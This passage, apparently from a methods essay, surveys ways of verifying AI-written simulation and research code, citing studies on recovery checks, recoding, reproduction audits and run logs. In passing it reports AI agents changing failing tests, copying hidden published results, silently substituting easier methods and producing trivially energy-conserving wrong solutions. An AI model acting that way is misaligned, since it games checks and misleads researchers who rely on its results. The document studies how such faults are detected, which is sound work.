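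This is good evidence that comparing results can find faults that expert reading misses, but it does not give a detection rate for either method. According to the abstract, "most" of the models took such shortcuts, but it gives no count of the faults. The finding also doesn't show that reading was redundant, since the experts may have noticed problems that barely changed the results. They were also rating the quality of the code, which may require less scrutiny than checking it against every entry in a specification. People who compare results also have an advantage, because a number that doesn't match gives them a reason to look for the cause.

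### Why the swap shows in the results

As an illustration with numbers that are not from the preprint, suppose the answers to two questions have a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1. Each question loses 30 percent of its answers at random, independently of the other, and the code fills every gap with that question's average.

A filled-in value lies exactly at the average, so it adds nothing to the variance or the covariance. Only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of people have real answers to both questions, which reduces the covariance from 0.6 to 0.294. Each variance falls from 1 to 0.7. The correlation becomes

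0.294 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.42

EM would return about 0.6. In a factor analysis of several such questions with equal loadings, the swap would reduce each loading from 0.77 to 0.65. With 1,000 people, sampling error in the correlation is only about 0.02 or 0.03, so the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

A recovery check would therefore expose this swap as well, provided that its artificial data contain gaps. A check on complete data never reaches the faulty lines. The amount and pattern of missing answers matter too:

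| Missing answers | Correlation after filling with averages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| 5% of each question, independently | 0.57 |
| 30% of each question, independently | 0.42 |
| 30% of people, who skip both questions | 0.60 |

In the last row, the covariance and the variances shrink by the same factor, so the correlation is correct even though the method is wrong. Also comparing the variances would show that they are 30 percent too small.

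The result also depends on how often the fallback runs. The average correlation is 0.42 if the fallback replaces EM in every replication and 0.58 if it does so in a tenth of them. A check with a tolerance of 0.05 would pass the code in the second case. A fallback that is itself a consistent estimator could pass even if it ran every time. Having the program count its fallbacks is a simpler way to detect them.

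### Comparing with published results instead of true values

The preprint's comparison was not a recovery check. In a recovery check, the expected answer is the true value in the generator, whereas these researchers compared the models' output with the results of an earlier study. The two comparisons can give different verdicts on the same code:

| Situation | Recovery check | Comparison with published results |
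|---|---|---|
| Code fills gaps with averages instead of using EM | Fails, if the data contain enough gaps | Differs |
| Generator and estimator both include the constant 1.7 | Passes | Differs, if the study reports the accuracy of the abilities |
| Code prints a standard deviation under the heading "RMSE" | Passes, if the check stops at the estimates | Differs |
| Code is right, but the method works badly in this setting | Fails | Agrees |
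| Code is right, but the published study had a bug | Passes | Differs |

Comparing a program's final output with published results tests more of the program than a recovery check does. Published results also show how poorly a correct program should perform in a difficult setting, which the true values alone can't show. A recovery check might therefore have missed some of the faults reported in the preprint.

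The comparison has to allow for random error in both studies. If each ran 500 replications and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15, each bias estimate has a Monte Carlo standard error of 0.0067. The standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.0095, so two correct programs could easily differ by 0.015.

A published result can also be wrong. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) cites an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The articles analyzed real data rather than simulations. The auditors could computationally reproduce the results of 85 percent of them, but found substantive coding errors in 26 articles. Some articles used a different model from the one they described, so a program that correctly followed the description would not match the published numbers.

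In other cases the article leaves out information that the programmer needs. When the agents in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* failed to match published values, the persistent errors that the researchers inspected came mainly from gaps in the documentation. Neither the article nor its supplement explained four choices about the sample, including how to treat a household income of 999,996, a code for "no answer". The original Stata file showed all four choices, but agents without it had to guess, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. Some other mismatches came from an inconsistency in the published values. A mismatch, like a failed recovery check, calls for investigation but doesn't by itself prove that the new code is wrong.

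### Predators and prey

The clearest count of simulations that ran but gave wrong results comes from ecology. Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Implement Agent-Based Models?*, asked language models to write a Python version of a well-documented simulation of predators and prey. An agent-based model simulates many individuals that follow simple rules, and records what happens to the population. (The "agents" here are the simulated animals, not AI systems.)

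The animals move at random on a grid and lose energy with each step. Prey eat food that grows back after a fixed time, and predators eat prey. An animal with enough energy may reproduce, and one with none dies. In each round the animals act in random order, and each tries to eat before it tries to reproduce. The AI models received these rules in a complete description that followed ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing agent-based models.

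Because the simulation is random, two correct programs never produce identical numbers. Fachada and colleagues therefore compared distributions, using an established version written in NetLogo, a language for agent-based models, as the baseline:

1. Run each new program for five rounds to find crashes and output in the wrong format.
2. Run the survivors 30 times for 4,000 rounds each, and do the same with the NetLogo program.
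3. Record six quantities in every round, such as the numbers of prey and predators. This gives about 24,000 numbers per run.
4. Condense these into a few summary dimensions that keep at least 80 percent of the variation between runs.
5. Test whether the two sets of runs could have come from the same distribution.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second set of parameter values, which produces denser populations.

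The test in step 5 uses a quantity called the energy distance:

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are two runs of the NetLogo program, Y and Y′ are two runs of the new one, and E|X − Y| is the average distance between a run of one program and a run of the other. If both programs produce the same distribution of results, runs from different programs are on average no further apart than runs from the same program, and the formula gives zero. A program matched the baseline if the test found no significant difference at the 1 percent level for either set of parameter values.

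The results cover 16 models with six attempts each:

| Model | Ran in full, of 6 | Matched the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 4 | 0 |
| Nine other models | 0 each | 0 |

Of the 35 programs that ran in full, 15 (43 percent) gave different results from the baseline. Each of the 15 had a p-value below 0.001 for at least one set of parameter values, so the differences were not borderline. Three of them, one by DeepSeek-R1 and two by Mistral Large, failed only with the second set. A test with the first set alone would have accepted these three, which supports the earlier advice to vary the true values in a recovery check.

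A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a test with 30 runs on each side could miss a small deviation, and only two sets of parameter values were tried. The programs that matched also differed widely in speed. The slowest, by Grok 3, needed more than seven and a half hours for a single run with the second set of values, compared with 20 seconds for NetLogo. Correct code can be too slow to use in a simulation study, let alone to check with hundreds of replications.

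Fachada and colleagues tested the models available in July 2025 and did not let them run their code, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. The task may have been easier than most because the description was unusually complete and had been public since 2015, along with versions of the program in other languages. The researchers know of no public version in Python, however. They measured code properties such as length and complexity only for programs that matched the baseline, so the study cannot show whether a careful reader would have found the faults in the other 15.

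### Letting the model run its code

Current agents run their code, which removes many failures. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. The models worked either as chatbots, which only wrote the script, or as agents, which could run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. The success rate was 84 percent for chatbots and 97 percent for agents. Most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script.

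Galiani and colleagues report a rise from 79 to 97 percent for two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Singh and colleagues cite the same percentages and add that every remaining failure was silent, meaning the code ran but returned wrong numbers.

Across all six models, agents removed almost all of the loud failures, in which a script crashed or did not return every result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it returned every result but with a wrong value. If nearly all of the agents' 3 percent failure rate was silent, and agents had halved the silent failures, then roughly 6 percent of the chatbots' scripts failed silently and roughly 10 percent failed loudly. Among scripts that returned every result, the share with a wrong value would have fallen from about 7 to 3 percent. An agent's output is therefore more likely to be right than a chatbot's, but when it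 is wrong, there is usually no error message.

Galiani and colleagues could recognise the wrong values because they had the correct answers to their 40 tasks. A recovery check could give an agent similar feedback on a new program, but they did not test this. Agents also sometimes respond to a failed test by changing the test.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have run both a recovery check and a code review on the same AI-written programs and counted what each found. The psychometric preprint comes closest, using both expert review and comparison with published results.

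Gurdil and colleagues examined data from generators written by ChatGPT 3.5 alongside data from generators they had written themselves. This resembles the first half of a recovery check, but the study assessed the quality of the data, not how well a reader would have judged the code. Koçak (2025), in *Examination of ChatGPT's Performance as a Data Analysis Tool*, covered the second half by simulating data for factor analysis, having ChatGPT-4o analyse them twice, a week apart, and comparing the results with those from R code.

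*Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) presents a benchmark that checks each AI-written program in two ways. It automatically compares the program's arguments with those in a correct version, then runs the program and compares its output with a reference simulation. The researchers included the second check because code with a small parameter mistake can still run but simulate the wrong thing. The first check can't replace a reviewer for a new simulation, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

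Singh and colleagues wrote instructions for an AI agent to review code against more than 60 checks without running it. In a small invented project, the agent flagged all three planted errors, including a comment that described one kind of standard error above code that calculated another. But the errors were few and of kinds the team already knew to look for, so the test provides little evidence about whether the agent would catch the substitutions that the psychometric experts missed.

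A direct comparison would give reviewers the full specification and the code, and run a recovery check on the same code using a generator written by someone who had not seen the code. It would also need another way to identify faults, to count those that both the reviewers and the recovery check miss. The programs from the psychometric preprint would be a good starting point because they already have expert reviews and published results to compare with.

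## Which other checks catch what recovery misses?

A recovery check takes its correct answer from the generator, so it cannot expose a mistake that the generator shares with the estimator. Other checks take the answer from a hand calculation, the written specification, a second program, a published study, or a mathematical property that every correct answer has. A few deviations cannot be detected from any number, so the researcher needs a record of what ran to find them.

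### Values calculated by hand

The cheapest check needs only a calculator. For a person with ability θ = 1 and an item with a = 1 and b = 0, the specified two-parameter formula gives

1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731

If the code includes the constant 1.7, the probability is 0.846 instead of 0.731. If the researcher has the generator draw 10,000 answers from such a person, the standard error of the proportion correct is about 0.0044, so the gap is about 26 standard errors. This check exposes the constant even if the estimator contains it too, because the 0.731 comes from the specification rather than the code.

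If the program has a function that returns the probability, the researcher can call it directly and skip the random draws. But the draws also test the line of code that turns a probability into an answer.

Less convenient values, such as θ = 1, a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, distinguish several mistakes at once:

| Exponent in the code | Probability |
|---|---|
| a(θ − b), as specified | 0.679 |
| 1.7a(θ − b) | 0.782 |
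| aθ + b | 0.881 |
| aθ − b | 0.731 |
| b(θ − a), with the parameters swapped | 0.438 |

Hand calculation can also check the reporting code, which many recovery checks don't test. Suppose the true difficulty is 0.5 and the researcher enters three made-up estimates, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The bias is 0.2 and the RMSE is √(0.14/3), about 0.216. Code that prints the standard deviation under the heading "RMSE" would give 0.1, and code that divides by R − 1 would give 0.265.

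Calculating each value takes a few minutes. The method covers only steps simple enough for a person to work out, and someone who misreads the specification will calculate the wrong value.

### Tests written from the specification

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much a test's effectiveness depends on what its author has read. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some edge cases, such as what to do with an empty list. A second model then wrote tests for each function without seeing the code. Only the tester's instructions changed between conditions, except in one condition that had twice as many tests. A hidden set of handwritten tests determined whether each function was correct.

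Of the 48 functions written for the eight main tasks, 30 contained a bug:

| What the tester received | Bugs detected, of 30 | Functions correct after one round of repair |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 | 42% |
| The request, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 | – |
| The request, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 | 60% |
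| The request and the full specification as a paragraph | 27 | – |
| The request and the full specification as a list, with one test per rule | 30 | 100% |

Even after the edge-case tests were repaired a second time, the tests based on the list of rules led by 38 percentage points. They also raised fewer false alarms. On three further tasks, the edge-case tests wrongly rejected correct code in 33 percent of checks, while the rule-based tests never did. For a function that converted positive numbers into spreadsheet column names, the tests written without the rules repeatedly required an error for 0, although the specification did not.

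The 38 points probably overstate what a researcher would gain. Many of the bugs arose because the coding model was never given the rules its code had to follow. A model given a full specification should make fewer of these mistakes. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part, the 45 valid programs contained no bugs, so better tests could not help.

The limits of the tests are more likely to carry over to simulation code. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 bugs instead of 30. A rule also needs a well-chosen test input. For a rule that required a size of at least 1, the tester tried only 0, which the code already rejected, and so missed that the code accepted −1.

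Haeri and Ghelichi also built a system that revised its code and tests together. It ended with 72 percent of functions correct, the same as with edge-case tests and well below the 100 percent reached with tests based on the rules.

The model calls cost about $6 to $7 per thousand tasks. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules, about five per task, because someone has to know what the code should do in unusual cases. A simulation specification already contains many of the rules, and each entry can become a test.

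### A second program from the same specification

In independent recoding, another person or model writes the whole program again from the specification alone. The researcher then runs each estimator on both programs' data. Suppose the true discrimination is 1, program A contains the constant 1.7 in both parts, and program B does not contain it. With very large samples, the estimates are:

| | A's estimator | B's estimator |
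|---|---|---|
| A's data | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| B's data | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Each program passes its own recovery check, but the crossed runs show that they disagree. A value calculated by hand then shows which one is wrong.

This comparison can also reveal a wrong estimation method. Two maximum likelihood programs with the same settings should give nearly identical estimates from the same data, because the sampling error is the same for both. If the estimates differ in the second decimal place, one program may be using a different method or an unexpected default.

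*Read the Paper, Write the Code* tested recoding on 48 social science papers. Agents reimplemented the analyses from the data and a description of the methods, without seeing the original code or results. Of the best agent's coefficients, 91 percent had the same sign as the published ones, and more than 80 percent were within the published 95 percent confidence intervals.

When the results differed, it was most often because the paper's description was incomplete or inaccurate. One description did not say which code in the data stood for the Democratic Party, so one agent guessed 100 and another correctly guessed 200. Such a disagreement is useful before a simulation study runs, because the researcher can still clarify the specification.

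A single recoding is weak evidence about exactly what the description implies. When the researchers reran two agents on 20 of the papers, the overall quality of the reproductions was stable, but about half of the coefficients differed significantly between runs.

People make mistakes in recoding too. Pörtner, in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, reports on 146 research teams that estimated the same effect. Giving them a shared research design made their estimates agree less, partly because some teams did not follow it correctly. The estimates agreed more when the teams also had less freedom in cleaning and preparing the data. Simulated data need little cleaning, so a second simulation program avoids much of the variation that comes from this step.

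The second author must not see the first program or its results. In early versions of *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, agents that could see the published results often copied them. The final version hid the results, searched the agents' activity for forbidden files, and checked for numbers the agents had typed in without calculating.

Recoding takes more work than many other checks, since someone has to write and maintain a second program. It can also miss a mistake that appears in both programs, and separate models often make the same mistakes.

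### Published results as the answer

A published study's results can also serve as the known answer, though a mismatch can have many causes. Recent large-scale reproductions in economics show how to interpret a mismatch.

Schwartz and colleagues ran their AI workflow on material from five leading economics journals and found discrepancies in about 78 percent of cases. Other projects suggest much higher reproducibility. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science*, the audit of 110 articles mentioned earlier, reproduced more than 85 percent of published claims. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), another AI workflow succeeded for 87 percent of 92 studies that used a particular regression method, and incomplete materials caused the failures.

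These figures are compatible because they count different things. The second workflow checked up to three regressions per study, whereas a single mismatch anywhere in an article or its appendix may be enough for a flag. The 48 papers in the recoding experiment had an average of 296 table entries each. If each entry had a 0.5 percent chance of a mismatch, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

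1 − 0.995²⁹⁶ = 0.77

Most articles could have at least one discrepancy even if 99.5 percent of the numbers matched. Schwartz and colleagues state that the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles, and their computations are less complete for the appendices than for the main text. The workflow itself may also cause a flag.

A small mistake can cause a large mismatch. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent. In such cases, a second programmer who treats one observation differently could get a very different number.

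The workflow also rewrote calculations to make them faster. Standard programming improvements were possible in 1,535 articles, and better mathematics or algorithms in 1,324. In 496 articles, a calculation became more than ten times as fast with similar or greater accuracy. When an agent speeds up a simulation, a researcher can run the slow and fast versions on the same saved data sets and compare every estimate, treating the slow version's results as the known answer. This can catch a commitment that the agent loses during a late rewrite.

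Reproduction is harder when the published material omits earlier steps. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58 percent when they started from the final data, but only 28 percent when they started from the raw data, because they then also had to reconstruct exclusions and variables.

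### Mathematical properties of a correct answer

Sometimes a researcher can test an answer without knowing it beforehand. At a maximum likelihood estimate, for example, the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. For a person's ability in the two-parameter model, with known item parameters, the slope is

Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ)

where xⱼ is 1 for a correct answer to item j and 0 for a wrong one, and Pⱼ is the probability of a correct answer at the estimated ability.

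This can expose the method that weights all items equally, which an ordinary recovery check can miss. Take two items with b = 0, one with a = 0.5 and the other with a = 2. Someone gets the first wrong and the second right. The equal-weight method estimates an ability of 0, where both probabilities are 0.5 and the slope is

0.5(0 − 0.5) + 2(1 − 0.5) = 0.75

The slope should be zero at the maximum, so the code did not maximise the likelihood. The correct estimate is 0.86. This check takes a few lines of code, which should be based on the specification and not on the estimator.

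Checks of other properties catch little because those properties are too general. For example, the probability of a correct answer should be 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, but this is also true with the extra constant.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system for simulations in physics and related fields. One AI agent turns a request into a specification, and another writes and runs the solver. Before the run, a Judge Agent checks the plan, including, for instance, whether the units are consistent and whether the equations have a single, stable solution. If the plan fails, the system can redesign it up to three times. After the run, the Judge checks whether the result respects physical limits and conserves quantities such as mass.

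Without the Judge, 56 of 134 cases (42 percent) gave silently wrong results, meaning the result looked right but fell outside the accepted error compared with an expert's solution, and the user got no warning. The checks before the run reduced this to 8 cases, and the checks afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5 percent). Rejected requests and crashes do not count as silent failures, so a Judge that rejected everything would have none.

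The success rate is therefore as important as the 1.5 percent. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems from their own research, and the system solved 89 percent of them (64 of 72) with the Judge and 53 percent without it. Of the eight problems it didn't solve with the Judge, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory and one got a wrong answer. Three of the five rejections were correct because the problems had no well-defined solution.

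The scientists judged the results on their own problems against their own earlier solutions, so they were well informed but had no common standard of accuracy. A coordinator from outside the company that develops the system collected these problems before any were run. Yang, the paper's sole author and the company's founder, supplied the other 62 cases, including 12 that had been used to design the Judge. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra attempts allowed after a rejection.

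The checks assume that the specification, which a language model writes, is correct. The model got the equations wrong for four of 20 deliberately difficult requests. The paper reports in one place that the Judge caught all four errors and in another that it caught 75 percent. Three were corrected automatically and one needed a person to clarify the request, which may explain the difference.

Both remaining silent failures occurred in problems where a tiny change can switch the system from one solution to another, as when a compressed column can buckle to either side. Each solution satisfies the equations, so the Judge could not determine which one was right. The Judge increased running time by 12 percent on average. Yang estimates that similar checks would take a person two to four hours per problem.

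**Convergence.** When a program solves an equation on a grid, its error should shrink at a known rate as the grid gets finer. Halving the spacing halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order method. *CodePDE* (2025) applied this test to AI-written solvers. GPT-4o mini's solvers failed only 8.6 percent of the time because they usually used simple first-order methods. A pass doesn't show that the code uses the requested method unless the researcher also compares the measured rate with the rate the specification implies.

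Rushdi's *When LLMs Solve ODEs* studies a related problem, in which language models themselves produce the numerical solution of a differential equation. Two measures can check such a solution without comparing it to a correct one. The conservation residual measures how much a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, changes over time. Step consistency measures whether each part of the solution follows the equation.

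A weight on a frictionless spring shows what the first measure misses. Its position x and velocity v can be scaled so that x² + v² should always equal 1. Suppose the weight starts at x = 1, and the solution is

x = cos(0.98t), v = −sin(0.98t)

A solution for a swinging weight can conserve energy perfectly and still be wrong. In this example, the total energy is always 1, but the weight swings 2 percent too slowly, so after 25 swings it is on the wrong side. A step-consistency check catches the mistake immediately, because the position changes 2 percent more slowly than the stated velocity requires. When a prompt told models to conserve energy, some produced wrong solutions that conserve it trivially.

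Within each of six models, step consistency ranked solutions well by their true error, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.99. A ranking shows which of two solutions is worse, but not whether either is accurate enough. Step consistency also doesn't test whether the equation is right, so a good solution to the wrong equation would pass.

### Records of what ran

Suppose a study should have 500 replications but its results file contains only 480. The other 20 may have crashed, or an agent may have deleted them because they looked strange. The averages can look normal either way, and a reader who doesn't know the planned number has no reason to suspect that any are missing.

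Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, make the general argument with two studies that deliver identical files. Both lack the same file, which one study's approved plan required and the other's made optional. A reviewer who sees only the delivered files, however skilled, has no basis for treating the studies differently.

Their solution is a study contract, a plan that a person approves before the study starts. It lists every expected run and the changes the agent may make. The software stores a digital fingerprint of the approved plan, so any later edit invalidates the approval. If the plan lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24. A retry counts as another attempt at the same run.

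Waks and Glocker tested eight pairs of study packages, each with a sound version and a faulty one. Eighteen AI models reviewed them without the approved plan. Six of the faults left a visible contradiction, such as a broad claim with only internal evidence, and 16 to 18 models flagged each of these. The other two faults were omissions. Only two models flagged the missing description of how the data were split, and one flagged the missing results file.

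A simple program that had the approved plan caught all eight faults without a false alarm, but it also had a rule for the specific fault in each pair. The prompt told the AI models to abstain if they lacked information, and none of them called a faulty package sound. The test illustrates the argument but does not measure how much a contract would help in practice.

A complete record also shows how many versions an agent tried. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes agents that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The system logged the search, then evaluated the methods on data the search had not used. A coding agent that keeps revising a program until it passes a recovery check can similarly fit the program to that check, so the researcher should log each attempt and save some true values for a final test.

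Writing a log takes little work, but the agent must not be able to edit it. Even an accurate log shows only that the study followed its plan, which may be wrong.

### A sequence for one simulation study

Suppose a researcher wants an AI model to write a study of how well maximum likelihood recovers the two-parameter model on tests of 20 and 40 items, with 500 replications for each length. If time is short, the second program is the first step to drop because it takes the most time. The hand-calculated values are worth keeping even for a small study.

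1. **Write the specification.** The researcher writes it, including the tolerances, the rule for failed estimates and the list of 1,000 expected runs. Another model looks for ambiguities, and the researcher settles them in the text. The coding model sees the whole specification, except for the seeds and true values saved for the final test.
2. **Prepare the tests.** The researcher calculates five to ten values by hand. A colleague, or a model in a new session, writes at least one test for each entry in the specification. The coding model sees neither the tests nor the expected values.
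3. **Write the program.** The coding model writes the generator, the estimator and the reporting code as separate parts. It can write tests for its own use, but they do not count towards approval.
4. **Run the prepared tests.** The researcher runs them and tells the coding model which requirement failed, without giving the expected number. Only the test's author may change a test, and only if it contradicts the specification.
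5. **Check recovery.** A colleague or a new session writes a separate generator from the specification, without seeing the program. If the check fails, the coding model may see the data and true values from that run. The final test uses the saved seeds and true values.
6. **Compare with a second program or a published study.** The author of the second program sees only the specification. Neither author sees the other's code or results until both programs are finished. If the researcher uses a published study, its results stay hidden from the coding model.
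7. **Run the study.** Software that the coding model cannot edit records every run, including failures and retries. The researcher compares this record with the list of 1,000 and approves any change to the specification in writing.
8. **Check the files before sharing them.** The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) describes a free-standing check for this step. Metacheck looks for common problems such as missing files and libraries, then tries to run the shared code and reproduce the reported results. It runs on the researcher's own computer and does not need a language model.
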